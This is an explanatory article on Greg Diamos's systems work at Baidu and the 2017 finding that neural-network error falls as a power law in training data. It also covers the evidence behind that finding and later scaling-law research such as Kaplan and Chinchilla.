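# Greg Diamos and the 2017 finding that deep learning scaling is predictable

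## Who is Greg Diamos, and why did Baidu study scaling?

Gregory Diamos is a computer systems engineer who builds the software that trains and runs neural networks on large numbers of processors. He co-wrote a December 2017 paper with eight others at Baidu Research, the research arm of the Chinese search company Baidu. *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang et al., 2017) reported that a neural network's error falls along a simple curve, a power law, as its training data grows. Such formulas are now called scaling laws, and developers of large language models use them to plan training runs.

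Diamos came to the subject from hardware. In a podcast interview on Connected Social Media, he describes growing up in the Arizona desert with a garage full of old IBM machines that his mother, a database administrator at the company, had saved from the dumpster. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, he led development of GPU Ocelot, a compiler for programs written for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Ocelot took PTX, the intermediate instruction language used by NVIDIA's GPU programs, and translated it into instructions for ordinary x86 processors while the program ran. The same program could then run on either kind of chip without recompilation, and could even switch between them. *The Design and Implementation Ocelot's Dynamic Binary Translator*, a 2009 technical report by Diamos, reports tests on over 100 applications. His doctoral thesis,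 *Harmony* (2012), also addressed how to program machines that mix several kinds of processor.

He then worked at NVIDIA on compiler and chip-design technologies that went into its Volta GPU, according to a conference biography, O'Reilly's *Greg Diamos* (2018). By the time of that biography, he was leading computer systems research at Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab. He later worked at Landing AI and was a fellow at the chip maker AMD. He also co-founded the language-model company Lamini in 2022 and left it in 2024, according to CRN's *AMD Hires Team Behind Instinct-Boosting AI ISV Lamini*. By October 2025 he was publishing research at the database company RelationalAI.

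### Some definitions

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and the number of parameters is the model's size. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on a collection of examples called the training set. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is cross-entropy: take the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what actually came next, and average over all predictions. A confident wrong guess adds a lot to the loss.

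Low error on the training set proves little, since a big enough network can memorise its examples. What matters is generalization error: how wrong the model is, on average, on examples that it did not train on. Researchers estimate it on a set of examples that they hold back. A learning curve, in the sense of the 2017 paper, plots generalization error against the size of the training set. (Many people use the same phrase for error plotted against training time, which is a different thing.)

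A learning curve follows a power law if

error = α × m^β

where m is the number of training examples, α is a constant and β, the exponent, is a negative number. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log(error) = log(α) + β × log(m), which is a straight line with slope β. Ten times as much data multiplies the error by 10^β. With β = −0.5, a value common in learning theory, that leaves 32% of the error; with β = −0.1 it leaves 79%. A real curve must also flatten out eventually at the irreducible error, which no amount of data or computation removes. Mislabelled test examples are one source of it.

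Much of the lab's early work used recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads a sequence one step at a time, carrying forward a summary of what it has read so far. RNNs were standard for speech and language before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

### Deep Speech 2 and the hours of speech

The lab's main early product was speech recognition for Baidu's search engine. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015), which Diamos co-wrote with many others, described a system that replaced a hand-built chain of components with a single network that turned audio into text. The English version trained on 11,940 hours of transcribed speech. One training run required tens of exaFLOPs (one exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations), which would have taken three to six weeks on a single GPU.

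Waiting six weeks for each result limited how many experiments the team could run, so the engineers spread each run over 8 or 16 GPUs. Every GPU held a copy of the network and processed its own share of the examples, and then the GPUs had to add up their results before the next step. The team wrote its own software for that exchange, which made whole training runs 2.5 times faster than a standard library did. Moving the calculation of the loss from the CPU to the GPU saved another 95 minutes on each pass through the English data. A training run then took three to five days.

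The team could therefore train the same network several times to see how the amount of data affected its errors. It drew random subsets of the English recordings, from 1% to 100%, and trained a network of the same design, with 68 million parameters, on each. It then measured word error rate, roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words, on a set of mostly clean recordings and on a noisy set.

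| Hours of training speech | Word error, regular set (%) | Word error, noisy set (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

Amodei and colleagues described this as a power law, with error falling by about 40% for each tenfold increase in data. They concluded that a speech system would keep improving with more labelled recordings. They also suspected that the variety of speakers, rooms and microphones mattered as much as the number of hours recorded, but lacked the labels to check.

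The numbers fit a single power law only loosely. On the regular set, the step from 120 to 1,200 hours cut the error by 53%, and the step from 1,200 to 12,000 hours cut it by 39%. The exponent therefore goes from about −0.33 to about −0.21, and between the last two rows it is only −0.17. This is roughly what one would expect if a network of fixed size were running out of capacity, although five points are too few to establish the cause. In a separate test of model size, the team enlarged one type of recurrent network from 18 million to 100 million parameters, and its error on the regular set fell from 10.59% to 7.78%. Increasing either the data or the model size also required more computation.

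### Persistent RNNs

More arithmetic is only a problem if the hardware is already busy, and on RNNs it mostly wasn't. An RNN layer computes its state at time t as

h(t) = σ(W × x(t) + U × h(t−1) + b)

where x(t) is the input from the layer below, W and U are matrices of parameters (weights), b is an offset and σ is a simple nonlinear function. A GPU can work out W × x(t) for every time step at once. The term with U has to wait for the previous step. Standard software called a fresh matrix multiplication at each step, and every call fetched the whole of U again from memory outside the processor chip. The GPU spent most of its time waiting for numbers it had held a moment earlier.

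The usual remedy was to process many recordings together, in a "mini-batch" of about 64, so the GPU did more arithmetic each time it fetched U. That used more memory, because training has to keep every layer's activations (its intermediate outputs) for every time step. For a thirty-second recording and a mini-batch of 64, one layer's activations took 1.3 gigabytes, about a hundred times as much as its weights. A 12-gigabyte GPU could hold about nine such layers.

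In *Persistent RNNs* (2016), Diamos, Sengupta and colleagues avoided the repeated fetching with a program that starts once and stays on the chip for the whole sequence. It first copies U into the registers, the small and very fast memory beside the arithmetic units, and keeps it there. Each thread on an NVIDIA Titan X GPU has room for 896 bytes of weights, so 6,144 threads can hold 5.5 megabytes, just enough for a 1,152 by 1,152 matrix. Each of the chip's 24 processor cores holds 48 rows. At every time step, a core reads the previous activations, multiplies them by its rows, writes out 48 new activations, and waits at a barrier for the other cores to finish before starting the next step.

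With a mini-batch of four recordings, throughput rose from 0.099 to 2.8 trillion operations per second, a gain of nearly 30 times. This is the most favorable comparison, since the ordinary method reached about 1.5 trillion at a mini-batch of 64, where the gain was closer to twofold. But the method was meant to make small batches efficient. Going from 64 recordings per GPU to four cut the memory for activations 16-fold, which made networks of over 100 layers possible on the same hardware. It also let more GPUs share a run. Diamos and colleagues found that training needed more passes over the data once the total batch grew beyond 512 to 1,024 recordings. At four recordings per GPU, a total batch of 512 can be split across 128 GPUs. A later paper, *Sparse Persistent RNNs* (2018), adapted the method to networks in which many of the weights are zero.

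### Mixed-precision training

Persistent RNNs suited only one kind of network, but a second project, with NVIDIA, changed the arithmetic used in training and remained useful after RNNs fell out of favor. Neural networks at the time trained with 32-bit numbers. Numbers of 16 bits take half the memory and half the time to move, and newer GPUs multiply them faster, but they are less precise, and anything smaller than 2^−24, about 0.00000006, turns into zero. Training depends on very small corrections, so losing them can ruin a model.

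The recipe that Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, proposed goes like this for each training step:

1. Keep a master copy of the weights in 32 bits, and round it to 16 bits for use in this step.
2. Run the network in 16 bits, but add up long sums of products in 32 bits.
3. Multiply the loss by a constant, for example 8. Every gradient (the direction and size of the correction to each weight) then comes out eight times larger, and fewer of them vanish to zero.
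4. Divide the gradients by the same constant and apply the correction to the 32-bit master copy.

The master copy matters because 16-bit addition loses a correction when the weight is more than about 2,000 times larger. On a Mandarin speech model, training without the master copy lowered accuracy by 80% in relative terms, while training with it matched the 32-bit result. Only some networks needed loss scaling (steps 3 and 4). One object detector failed to train without it. With a scaling factor of 8, the detector scored 77.1%, compared with 76.9% in full precision.

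Across image, speech and translation models, Narang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, and memory use roughly halved. Individual operations ran two to six times faster on a Volta GPU where arithmetic or memory speed had been the limit, but they left the speedup for complete training runs to future work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends 32-bit master weights for long training runs of language models. But *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that the newer bfloat16 format has a wider range and doesn't need loss scaling.

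Diamos also worked on shrinking models and on speech synthesis. *Block-Sparse Recurrent Neural Networks* (Narang, Undersander and Diamos, 2017) set whole blocks of weights to zero during training, which made speech models nearly ten times smaller with a relative accuracy loss of 9% to 17%. *Deep Voice* (Arık, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2017) described a text-to-speech system that was built entirely from neural networks and ran faster than real time. Its successor, *Deep Voice 2* (2017), learned hundreds of voices from less than half an hour of speech each.

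### From faster training to forecasting

In early 2017, the interviewer in Gradient Flow's *Greg Diamos on building computer systems for deep learning and AI* introduced Diamos with the line "A big model, combined with big data, necessitates big compute". This matches the view in the persistent RNN paper that faster processors with more memory would allow larger models on bigger data sets, and so better accuracy. Diamos himself talked about where the computing power would come from. He thought a custom deep learning chip that beat the GPU was possible but unlikely, because chip design was expensive and GPUs were adding low-precision arithmetic anyway. He discussed low precision again in an interview recorded that October, TWIML's *Accelerating Deep Learning with Mixed Precision Arithmetic with Greg Diamos* (2018).

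Hestness and colleagues framed the problem as deciding how much data and computing power to buy to improve accuracy. Better network designs depend on what they call "unreliable epiphany", whereas a company has more control over how much data it collects and how many processors it runs. An accurate learning curve would let the company estimate the cost of a given improvement before paying for it.

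The Deep Speech 2 numbers were too rough for that. If error kept falling 40% with each tenfold increase in data, Baidu would have needed about 23 times as much speech, or some 270,000 hours, to halve the 8.46% error. At the shallower slope between the last two rows of the table, it would have needed about 60 times as much, or over 700,000 hours. The lab also didn't know whether the pattern held outside speech, or how it changed when the model grew along with the data.

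Diamos described what followed on the podcast years later, and his memory is not exact (he dates the scaling paper to 2016, not 2017). He credits the first striking plot to Jesse Engel, a materials scientist at the lab who was running sweeps over the speech system's settings. When Diamos later took over a group of about 40 researchers, he made the relationship in this plot the group's main question, and they spent about a year trying to find other kinds of data where it failed. The experiments in the resulting paper used roughly 50 years of GPU time.

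## What did the 2017 paper measure, and what did it find?

Learning theory had predicted power laws long before 2017, but with steep exponents, usually −0.5 or −1. In an appendix to their paper, Hestness and colleagues give the simple example of a program that estimates how often a fair coin lands heads by counting the heads in m flips. On average the estimate misses by about 0.4/√m, so the error is 0.04 after 100 flips and 0.02 after 400. Chance errors cancel out as the flips accumulate, but the average error falls only in proportion to 1/√m, which is a power law with an exponent of −0.5.

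In *Four Types of Learning Curves* (1992), Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto derived how fast error falls when a machine learns to make decisions from m examples. With noise-free labels, the error falls as 1/m if exactly one setting of the parameters is correct, and as 1/m² if a range of settings is correct. With noisy labels, it falls as 1/√m if the machine always gives the same answer to the same input, and as 1/m toward a constant if the machine answers partly at random. In *A universal theorem on learning curves*, Amari later proved that for noise-free problems with two classes, the average loss approaches d/m for any architecture, where d is the number of parameters.

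These results describe a model of fixed size trained on a very large number of examples. Neural networks in 2017 often had more parameters than examples, and engineers made them bigger when they got more data.

### Earlier experiments

People had also fitted power laws to real learning curves before. According to *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021), Cortes and colleagues did so in 1994 to decide whether a neural network was worth training in full. But most experiments with large amounts of data had covered only one application.

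Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, faced much the same choice as Baidu. To improve a grammar checker at Microsoft, they could work on the algorithm or collect more text. Their task was to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right answers, so nobody had to label it. Researchers typically used a million words, but Banko and Brill trained four simple learners on up to a billion, and accuracy was still rising at that size. Between a million and a billion words, the error rate fell from 3.8% to 1.2% on "then" and "than", and from 18.2% to 9.8% on "among" and "between". Those end points imply exponents of about −0.16 and −0.09, much closer to zero than the theory predicts.

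In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) trained an image network at Google on 10 million to 300 million automatically labelled pictures, then adapted it to find objects in other pictures. They reported that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of images. That trend can't continue indefinitely, as Viering and Loog point out, because a logarithm grows without limit and the score can't exceed 100%. Sun and colleagues also tested only four data sizes over a 30-fold range, which is too few to tell a logarithm from a power law. They used the same network and training schedule for every size, which they thought understated the benefit of more data.

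### How the team measured a curve

Hestness and colleagues applied the same procedure to translation, language modeling (predicting the next word or character), image classification and speech recognition. For each, they took a model design that had recently held the accuracy record on a large data set and reproduced the published result. They shuffled the data so that any part would resemble the whole, then took subsets, or shards, of 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, spanning two to three orders of magnitude in size. They scored every network on the same validation set, which shared no examples with the shards.

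The team then removed regularization, the techniques that keep a network from memorizing its training set. They wanted to find out how big a network has to be to fit a given amount of data, and regularization can hide that by reducing the network's effective capacity.

On the smallest shard, the team trained networks with different numbers of layers and units and kept the one with the lowest validation error. For the next shard, it trained larger networks with randomly sampled combinations of settings and again kept the best. In most cases the search included the batch size and the learning rate, which sets how big each correction to the parameters is. The final curve connects the lowest errors from each shard, so each point can come from a different network. This search presumably accounts for much of the 50 years of GPU time.

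The team didn't remove all regularization. The published translation results used dropout, which switches off random units during training, though the team found similar exponents without it. The image models still trained on flipped and recolored copies of the pictures. Choosing the best model and reporting its error on the same validation set makes the error look slightly too low, although a large validation set keeps this effect small.

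### Fixed networks and growing networks

For translation, the team also trained two networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters, on every shard of a German-to-English data set. Their errors followed a power law plus a constant, with exponents of −0.36 and −0.30, and flattened as the networks ran out of capacity. This experiment came closest to the theorists' assumptions, but the curves were still shallower than an exponent of −0.5 would give. The curve through the best network at each data size was shallower again, with an exponent of about −0.128, but it stayed straight for longer.

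Speech followed the same pattern. A network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at around 860 hours. A network with 87 million parameters stayed close to the line up to much larger amounts of audio. This makes it more likely that limited capacity was also why the fixed Deep Speech 2 network had gained less and less from extra recordings.

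### The exponents

Hestness and colleagues list these exponents for growing networks, shown here with what each would imply if the line continued. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is an RNN with gates that control what it stores. A recurrent highway network is an RNN that passes its state through several layers at every step. A ResNet is an image network with shortcuts around its layers.

| Task | Network | Error measured | Exponent | Cut in error from doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
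| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | LSTM with attention | Wrong word pieces | −0.128 | 8.5% | 225× |
| Predicting words | LSTM | Cross-entropy | −0.066 | 4.5% | 36,000× |
| Predicting words | Recurrent highway | Cross-entropy | −0.070 | 4.7% | 20,000× |
| Predicting characters | Recurrent highway | Cross-entropy | −0.094 | 6.3% | 1,600× |
| Classifying images | ResNet | Wrong first guess (top-1) | −0.309 | 19% | 9× |
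| Classifying images | ResNet | Cross-entropy | −0.350 | 22% | 7× |
| Recognizing speech | Deep Speech 2 | Wrong characters | −0.299 | 19% | 10× |
| Recognizing speech | Attention model | Wrong characters | −0.296 | 19% | 10× |

The last two columns are calculated from the power law. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^β, which is 2^−0.309 = 0.81 for images and 2^−0.066 = 0.955 for words. Halving the error takes about 9 times the data for images (2^(1/0.309)) and about 36,000 times for words (2^(1/0.066)). With an exponent of −0.5, halving the error would take only four times the data.

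The 36,000 is only an illustration, because English text is partly unpredictable and no model can remove that part of the loss. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) put the best word models of the time at 3.37 nats per word (a nat is the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). They set a target of 2.48, which they described as near the estimated lower bounds for English. Halving 3.37 would give 1.69, well below that target.

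The best network size also grew as a power law in the amount of data, with exponents below 1. For images the exponent was 0.57, so doubling the data raised the best parameter count by about 49%. For word prediction, the exponent was about 0.69 with two-layer LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, or 61% more parameters, and 0.78 with four-layer LSTMs. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos later listed 0.54 for speech, but the 2017 team had tried only a coarse range of speech model sizes and called those results less meaningful for that reason.

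### Three regions of a learning curve

Hestness and colleagues divided the learning curve of a real application into three regions:

- In the small data region, the network does no better than guessing. With fewer than about 25 pictures per class, the ResNets were wrong almost 99.9% of the time, which is what random guessing gives with 1,000 classes.
- In the power-law region, each extra example helps.
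- In the irreducible error region, the curve levels off. Besides wrong labels, inputs that don't determine the answer contribute to this floor.

The team saw the first two regions in real tasks but reached the third only on toy problems. It suggested using human performance as a rough guide to the error floor, since a network still has room to improve if people do better with the same information.

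### Better designs lowered the line without steepening it

The paper's most surprising claim was that a better architecture or optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) changes α but not β. Within one task, the curves for different networks were parallel lines. Going from two LSTM layers to four made the word models about 1.5% worse at every data size but didn't change the slope. Switching the character models' optimizer from plain stochastic gradient descent to Adam lowered the error by about 5%, and the exponents were nearly the same (−0.0936 and −0.0954). The models trained with Adam also needed 8 to 11 times as many parameters. The two speech systems had quite different encoders and decoders, but their exponents differed by only 0.003.

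If this held generally, architecture research would give a one-time gain, and the structure of the problem would determine how quickly more data reduces error. The team said it had not yet found anything that changed the exponent, and suggested trying changes to the data instead, such as filtering it.

However, the paper compared only three kinds of word model, two optimizers for one character model and two speech systems, all of them recurrent. It tested only one family of network each for translation and image classification. These results therefore provide little evidence about a design as different as the transformer. Later work tested the claim more widely.

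The paper also gives inconsistent exponents for its word models. The text reports −0.0656, plus or minus 1%, for all of them, but the summary table lists −0.070 for the recurrent highway network, which is 7% steeper. Predictions from the two values differ by about 1% for a tenfold increase in data. The difference matters more for long extrapolations, like the 36,000 and 20,000 in the table above.

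### Advice for engineers

The team's first suggestion was to use the line for debugging. When word models trained on 10% of the data began to drift above it, the team took this as a sign of bad settings. Larger batches and higher learning rates usually closed much of the gap.

The second was to search for architectures on small data sets. If the learning curves of different architectures have the same slope, they never cross, so the best design on a small shard should still be the best on a large one, and the search takes far less compute. With older methods, curves can cross. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees in which they crossed on 15 of 36 data sets. The small shard must also lie within the power-law region, and Hestness and colleagues warned that this is hard to check, because a badly initialized network can perform no better than guessing even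 when it has plenty of data.

Hardware designers can use the curves to estimate how much faster computers would improve accuracy, and so decide which applications to build chips for. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos found that the arithmetic per example grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the computation for one pass over a dataset of size m grows as about m^1.57 for images and m^1.69 for words. On those figures, ten times the computation would cut top-1 image error by about 36% and word cross-entropy by about 9%.

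The same reasoning applies to shortcuts like low-precision arithmetic and sparse networks, which Diamos had worked on. The 2017 paper suggested that a loss of up to 20% in accuracy might be easy to recover by using the extra speed to train larger models on more data. That is plausible for speech, where offsetting a 20% rise in error takes about 1.8 times the data, but less so for word models, where it takes about 16 times.

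### How strong is the evidence?

In several tasks, the biggest networks trained on the biggest shards tended to have errors above the line. Hestness and colleagues attributed this to harder optimization and to networks running out of capacity, and their longest runs already took six weeks. The word models support this explanation, since extra tuning brought them back to the line or just above it. But this makes the test somewhat circular, because if only the points above the line get extra tuning, more points will end up near it. Every point still comes from a trained network, so the errors are achievable. It is unclear whether equally thorough tuning everywhere would have given a lower or steeper curve.

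The translation exponent is less certain than its three decimal places suggest. It describes where the curve would go "if we project forward", and the larger models already deviate from the trend.

For image classification, the training sets ranged from 1 to 800 images per class, but models trained on fewer than about 25 per class did no better than random guessing. The power law therefore covers only about a 32-fold range of data, or five doublings.

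Top-5 image error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct class isn't among the network's five best guesses, had an exponent of −0.488. This is well outside the paper's main reported range of −0.07 to −0.35 and close to the theoretical value of −0.5. The summary table omits it, possibly because top-5 error isn't a proper distance measure, a point made in an appendix. The same networks on the same pictures therefore had exponents of −0.309, −0.350 or −0.488, depending on how the team measured error. This means the exponent isn't a property of the task alone, and the gap between the exponents for images and words can't be attributed purely to a difference in difficulty.

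Viering and Loog object more generally that the paper never compares the power law with other curves or analyzes how well it fits. The paper does give a fitting error of under 0.6% for the two fixed-size translation networks. Viering and Loog concluded that power laws were only "a good candidate". *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law papers, has a checklist of what such studies should report, which includes how they fitted the law and how they validated it.

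For the word models, the choice of curve makes little difference within the measured range but much more beyond it. With the constants that Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos list (α = 13.0, β = −0.066), the loss falls from about 5.3 nats on the smallest shard to 3.6 on the largest, which had 400 times as much text. A logarithmic curve through the same end points stays within about 2% of the power law between them. A power law that levels off at 2.48 nats, with an exponent of −0.16 for the part above that floor, stays within about 3%. But at 100 times the text of the largest shard, the logarithmic curve gives about 2.2 nats, the plain power law 2.6, and the curve with a floor 3.0. Fitting a floor tends to make the exponent steeper, and Viering and Loog cite later work that included one and found exponents of −0.3 and −0.7 for error rates.

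Later theory partly explains the shallow exponents. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) built a toy model that can produce a power law with any negative exponent, depending on the distribution of the data. This fits the 2017 team's suspicion that the slope comes from the structure of the problem, but the model doesn't predict the exponent for speech or English text.

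## Did the predictions hold, and who gets the credit?

By 2019 the Baidu researchers were using their curves to estimate the data and computing needed for much better models. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos took accuracy targets for five tasks from experts and earlier studies, then used the power laws to calculate how much data and how large a network each target would require. They also estimated how long one pass over the enlarged data set would take on a single accelerator similar to NVIDIA's V100 GPU.

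| Task | Error at the time | Target | Data | Parameters | One pass on one accelerator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting words | 3.37 nats per word | 2.48 | 100× | 23× | 84 years |
| Predicting characters | 1.30 bits per character | 0.70 | 971× | 456× | 9,600 years |
| Translation | 28% of word pieces | 12% | 750× | 90× | 44 years |
| Recognizing speech | 9.5% of characters | 4% | 33× | 6.6× | 93 days |
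| Classifying images | 19.4% of first guesses | 5% | 81× | 12× | 84 days |

For word models, the loss has to fall from 3.37 to 2.48, a factor of 1.36. With an exponent of −0.066, that takes about 100 times the data (1.36^(1/0.066)). The best network size grows as the data to the power 0.68, so the network has to be about 23 times larger (100^0.68). Word models at the time used roughly a billion parameters for a billion words, so reaching the target would take about 24 billion parameters and 77 billion words.

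Small changes in the exponent greatly change the result. With −0.070, the 2017 value for recurrent highway networks, the same target needs about 80 times the data. The constants listed for speech give about 20 times, not 33. A bigger problem is that the calculation has no error floor, although the targets for words and characters are close to such a floor. The figures of 100 and 971 are therefore probably too low for these networks.

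### Were the targets met?

Researchers have mostly stopped reporting these exact measures, so the comparison is rough.

- **Speech:** yes, on easier recordings. Gulati and colleagues' *Conformer* (2020) got 1.9% of words wrong on clean audiobook recordings and 3.9% on harder ones. Character error is normally lower than word error, but audiobooks are easier than much everyday speech.
- **Words:** yes, on different text. Shoeybi and colleagues' *Megatron-LM* (2019), a transformer with 8.3 billion parameters, reached about 2.38 nats per word on Wikipedia articles. Baidu had used shuffled single sentences, which give a model much less context to work with.
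- **Characters:** probably. Delétang and colleagues, in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), used a large language model to shrink a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, or 0.66 bits per byte. The model had probably seen some of that text in training.
- **Images:** not by 2022. Yu and colleagues' *CoCa* (2022) still got 9% of first guesses wrong on the ImageNet benchmark, with 2.1 billion parameters and billions of training images. The 2019 projection for 5% was 732 million parameters and 103 million images. Most of CoCa's images came from outside ImageNet, so this isn't a clean test, but wrong labels in ImageNet may put 5% out of reach.
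- **Translation:** unclear. Researchers now score whole translations, and the share of wrong word pieces has no obvious modern counterpart.

Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos planned how to train the large word model in about a week per pass through the data. Their plan took 2,048 accelerators, each running at 14.5% of its peak speed, because the model needed far more than the 32 gigabytes of memory on one chip and the chips repeatedly fetched the same numbers. They asked chip makers to support RNNs with more memory and larger on-chip caches, but noted that new designs were moving toward more arithmetic capacity instead.

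The bet on RNNs failed. A transformer processes all positions of a training text at once, which suits the arithmetic-heavy chips the authors were worried about. But transformers grew so large that they ran out of memory too. NVIDIA's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, and the on-chip cache grew from 6 megabytes on the V100 to 50 on the H100. Developers also routinely split a model's layers across chips, as the 2019 plan did.

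### Kaplan and Chinchilla

The 2017 curves relate error to data, with the network free to grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured transformers and fitted separate power laws for parameters, data and training computation. The exponents were about −0.076, −0.095 and −0.050, each holding when the other two weren't the bottleneck. They combined size and data in one formula, which Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, write as

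L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and the rest are fitted constants.

Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained over 400 transformers for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually called the Chinchilla paper after its final model. They fitted

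L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible error, which the 2017 team had described but left out of its lines for growing networks. The other two terms are the error added by having a finite model and finite data.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a larger model gets less data. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are about equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 20. Their 70-billion-parameter model beat larger models trained on less data.

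All three papers relate data to model size, but they answer different questions:

| Work | Question | Relation | Extra data for a model 10 times larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hestness and colleagues | Which network fits this data set best? | Parameters grow as data^0.68 (words) | About 30× |
| Kaplan and colleagues | How much data keeps overfitting small? | Data grows as parameters^0.74 | About 5.5× |
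| Hoffmann and colleagues | How should a fixed computing budget be split? | Data grows in proportion to parameters | 10× |

The Baidu team looked for the network with the lowest error on a given shard, regardless of how much compute training took. Kaplan's relation only requires enough data that a shortage doesn't hurt performance much. Neither rule covers how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data, so the Chinchilla result doesn't refute them.

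The conflict was over Kaplan and colleagues' separate advice on compute, which was to put most of any extra budget into model size. Under that advice, a model ten times larger would get only about 2.3 times the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) cites later work that traced part of the disagreement to differences in counting. In one analysis, including the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers, raised the fitted exponent for model size from 0.135 to 0.366.

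Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differed by up to 15% from what a standard formula gives. They refitted the scaling law with three different sets of counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time, which suggests the discrepancy has little effect on that ratio. But they kept the form of the Chinchilla law, so the test can't show whether that form is right.

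Videau and colleagues think the Chinchilla formula isn't quite right. It adds the penalties for model size and data as if they were independent, and on two large grids of training runs it was off by several percent for models with far too much or too little data for their size. Videau's team raised the sum of the two penalties to a fitted power before adding the constant E, which restores the interaction between size and data in Kaplan's formula. On models larger than those used for fitting, the average error fell from 1.48% to 0.47% on one grid and from 0.83% to 0.39% on the other. These improvements in predicted loss are small, but the gap between the two formulas' recommended token-to-parameter ratios widens as compute budgets grow, reaching 100-fold at the largest scales.

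It is also unclear how far the power law extends. In *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), Yan, Wei and colleagues cite evidence that loss falls more slowly than expected in very large models. They split cross-entropy into three parts and found that only one, which depends on how highly the model ranks the correct token, follows a robust power law. On Wikipedia text, though, this part fitted a power law only slightly better than total cross-entropy did across all 32 of their models (R² of 0.86 against 0.84, where 1 is a perfect fit).

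### Does architecture change the exponent?

The 2017 team had found that better designs lower the line without steepening it, but within each task it had compared only recurrent networks. Kaplan and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers. The two did about equally well on tokens near the start of a passage, but the LSTMs stopped benefiting from extra context after fewer than 100 tokens, while the transformers kept improving. The transformers also pulled ahead as the models grew.

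Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested the claim more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier estimate held that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain. They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of computing budgets and found different scaling exponents, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. They extrapolated this result to large budgets, added estimates from other work, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. Many of the other innovations they tested barely changed the exponent.

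The 2017 claim seems to hold for most improvements but not for the most important one, the transformer. Neither study repeats Baidu's measurement exactly, though, because Baidu varied the amount of data, while Kaplan and colleagues varied the model size and Gundlach and colleagues varied the computing budget. The transformer exception also weakens the paper's advice to search for architectures on small data sets, since a small test would have made the transformer look much less valuable than it turned out to be.

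There is no settled theory yet of when a design should change the slope. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues group scaling laws with empirical regularities such as Kepler's and Hooke's laws, and list predicting scaling laws as an open problem. According to Yan and colleagues, most existing derivations of scaling laws cover measures like squared error and don't extend to cross-entropy.

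### Can better data beat the power law?

The Baidu team had suggested filtering the data as another way to change the exponent. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues studied this idea in *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). Under a power law, most new examples are nearly redundant, so a learner might do better by keeping only the informative ones. They analyzed a simple model in which a perfect score ranks every example by difficulty. If the learner keeps a smaller and harder fraction as the pool grows, its error can fall exponentially with the number of examples it keeps. When data is scarce, the learner should keep the easy examples instead.

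In experiments on small images, ResNets trained on pruned data improved faster than a power law over the range tested. On ImageNet, most existing difficulty scores worked poorly. The team's own method grouped similar images into clusters and kept those far from the center of their cluster, discarding about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. That saves some training time but is far from exponential improvement. Pruning also requires collecting the full pool first, so faster improvement with the number of examples kept doesn't mean faster improvement with the number collected.

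Later work found more limits. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data Pruning and Neural Scaling Laws*, showed that methods that score examples and keep a small fraction can do worse than random selection. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found that the best amount of filtering depends on how much computation is available for training. A small, clean set works well for a short training run, but a long run has to repeat it many times. The model learns less from each repetition, so eventually adding lower-quality examples helps more than repeating the clean ones. Filtering clearly helps, but nobody has shown that it turns the power law into an exponential one for large models.

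### From predictable loss to predictable abilities

The Baidu paper's clearest documented influence on AI forecasting is at OpenAI, whose *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites it, among other work, for the idea that a model's final loss follows a power law in training compute. OpenAI fitted a power law with an error floor to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and predicted GPT-4's loss accurately. It also predicted the success rate on a selected set of programming problems, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict.

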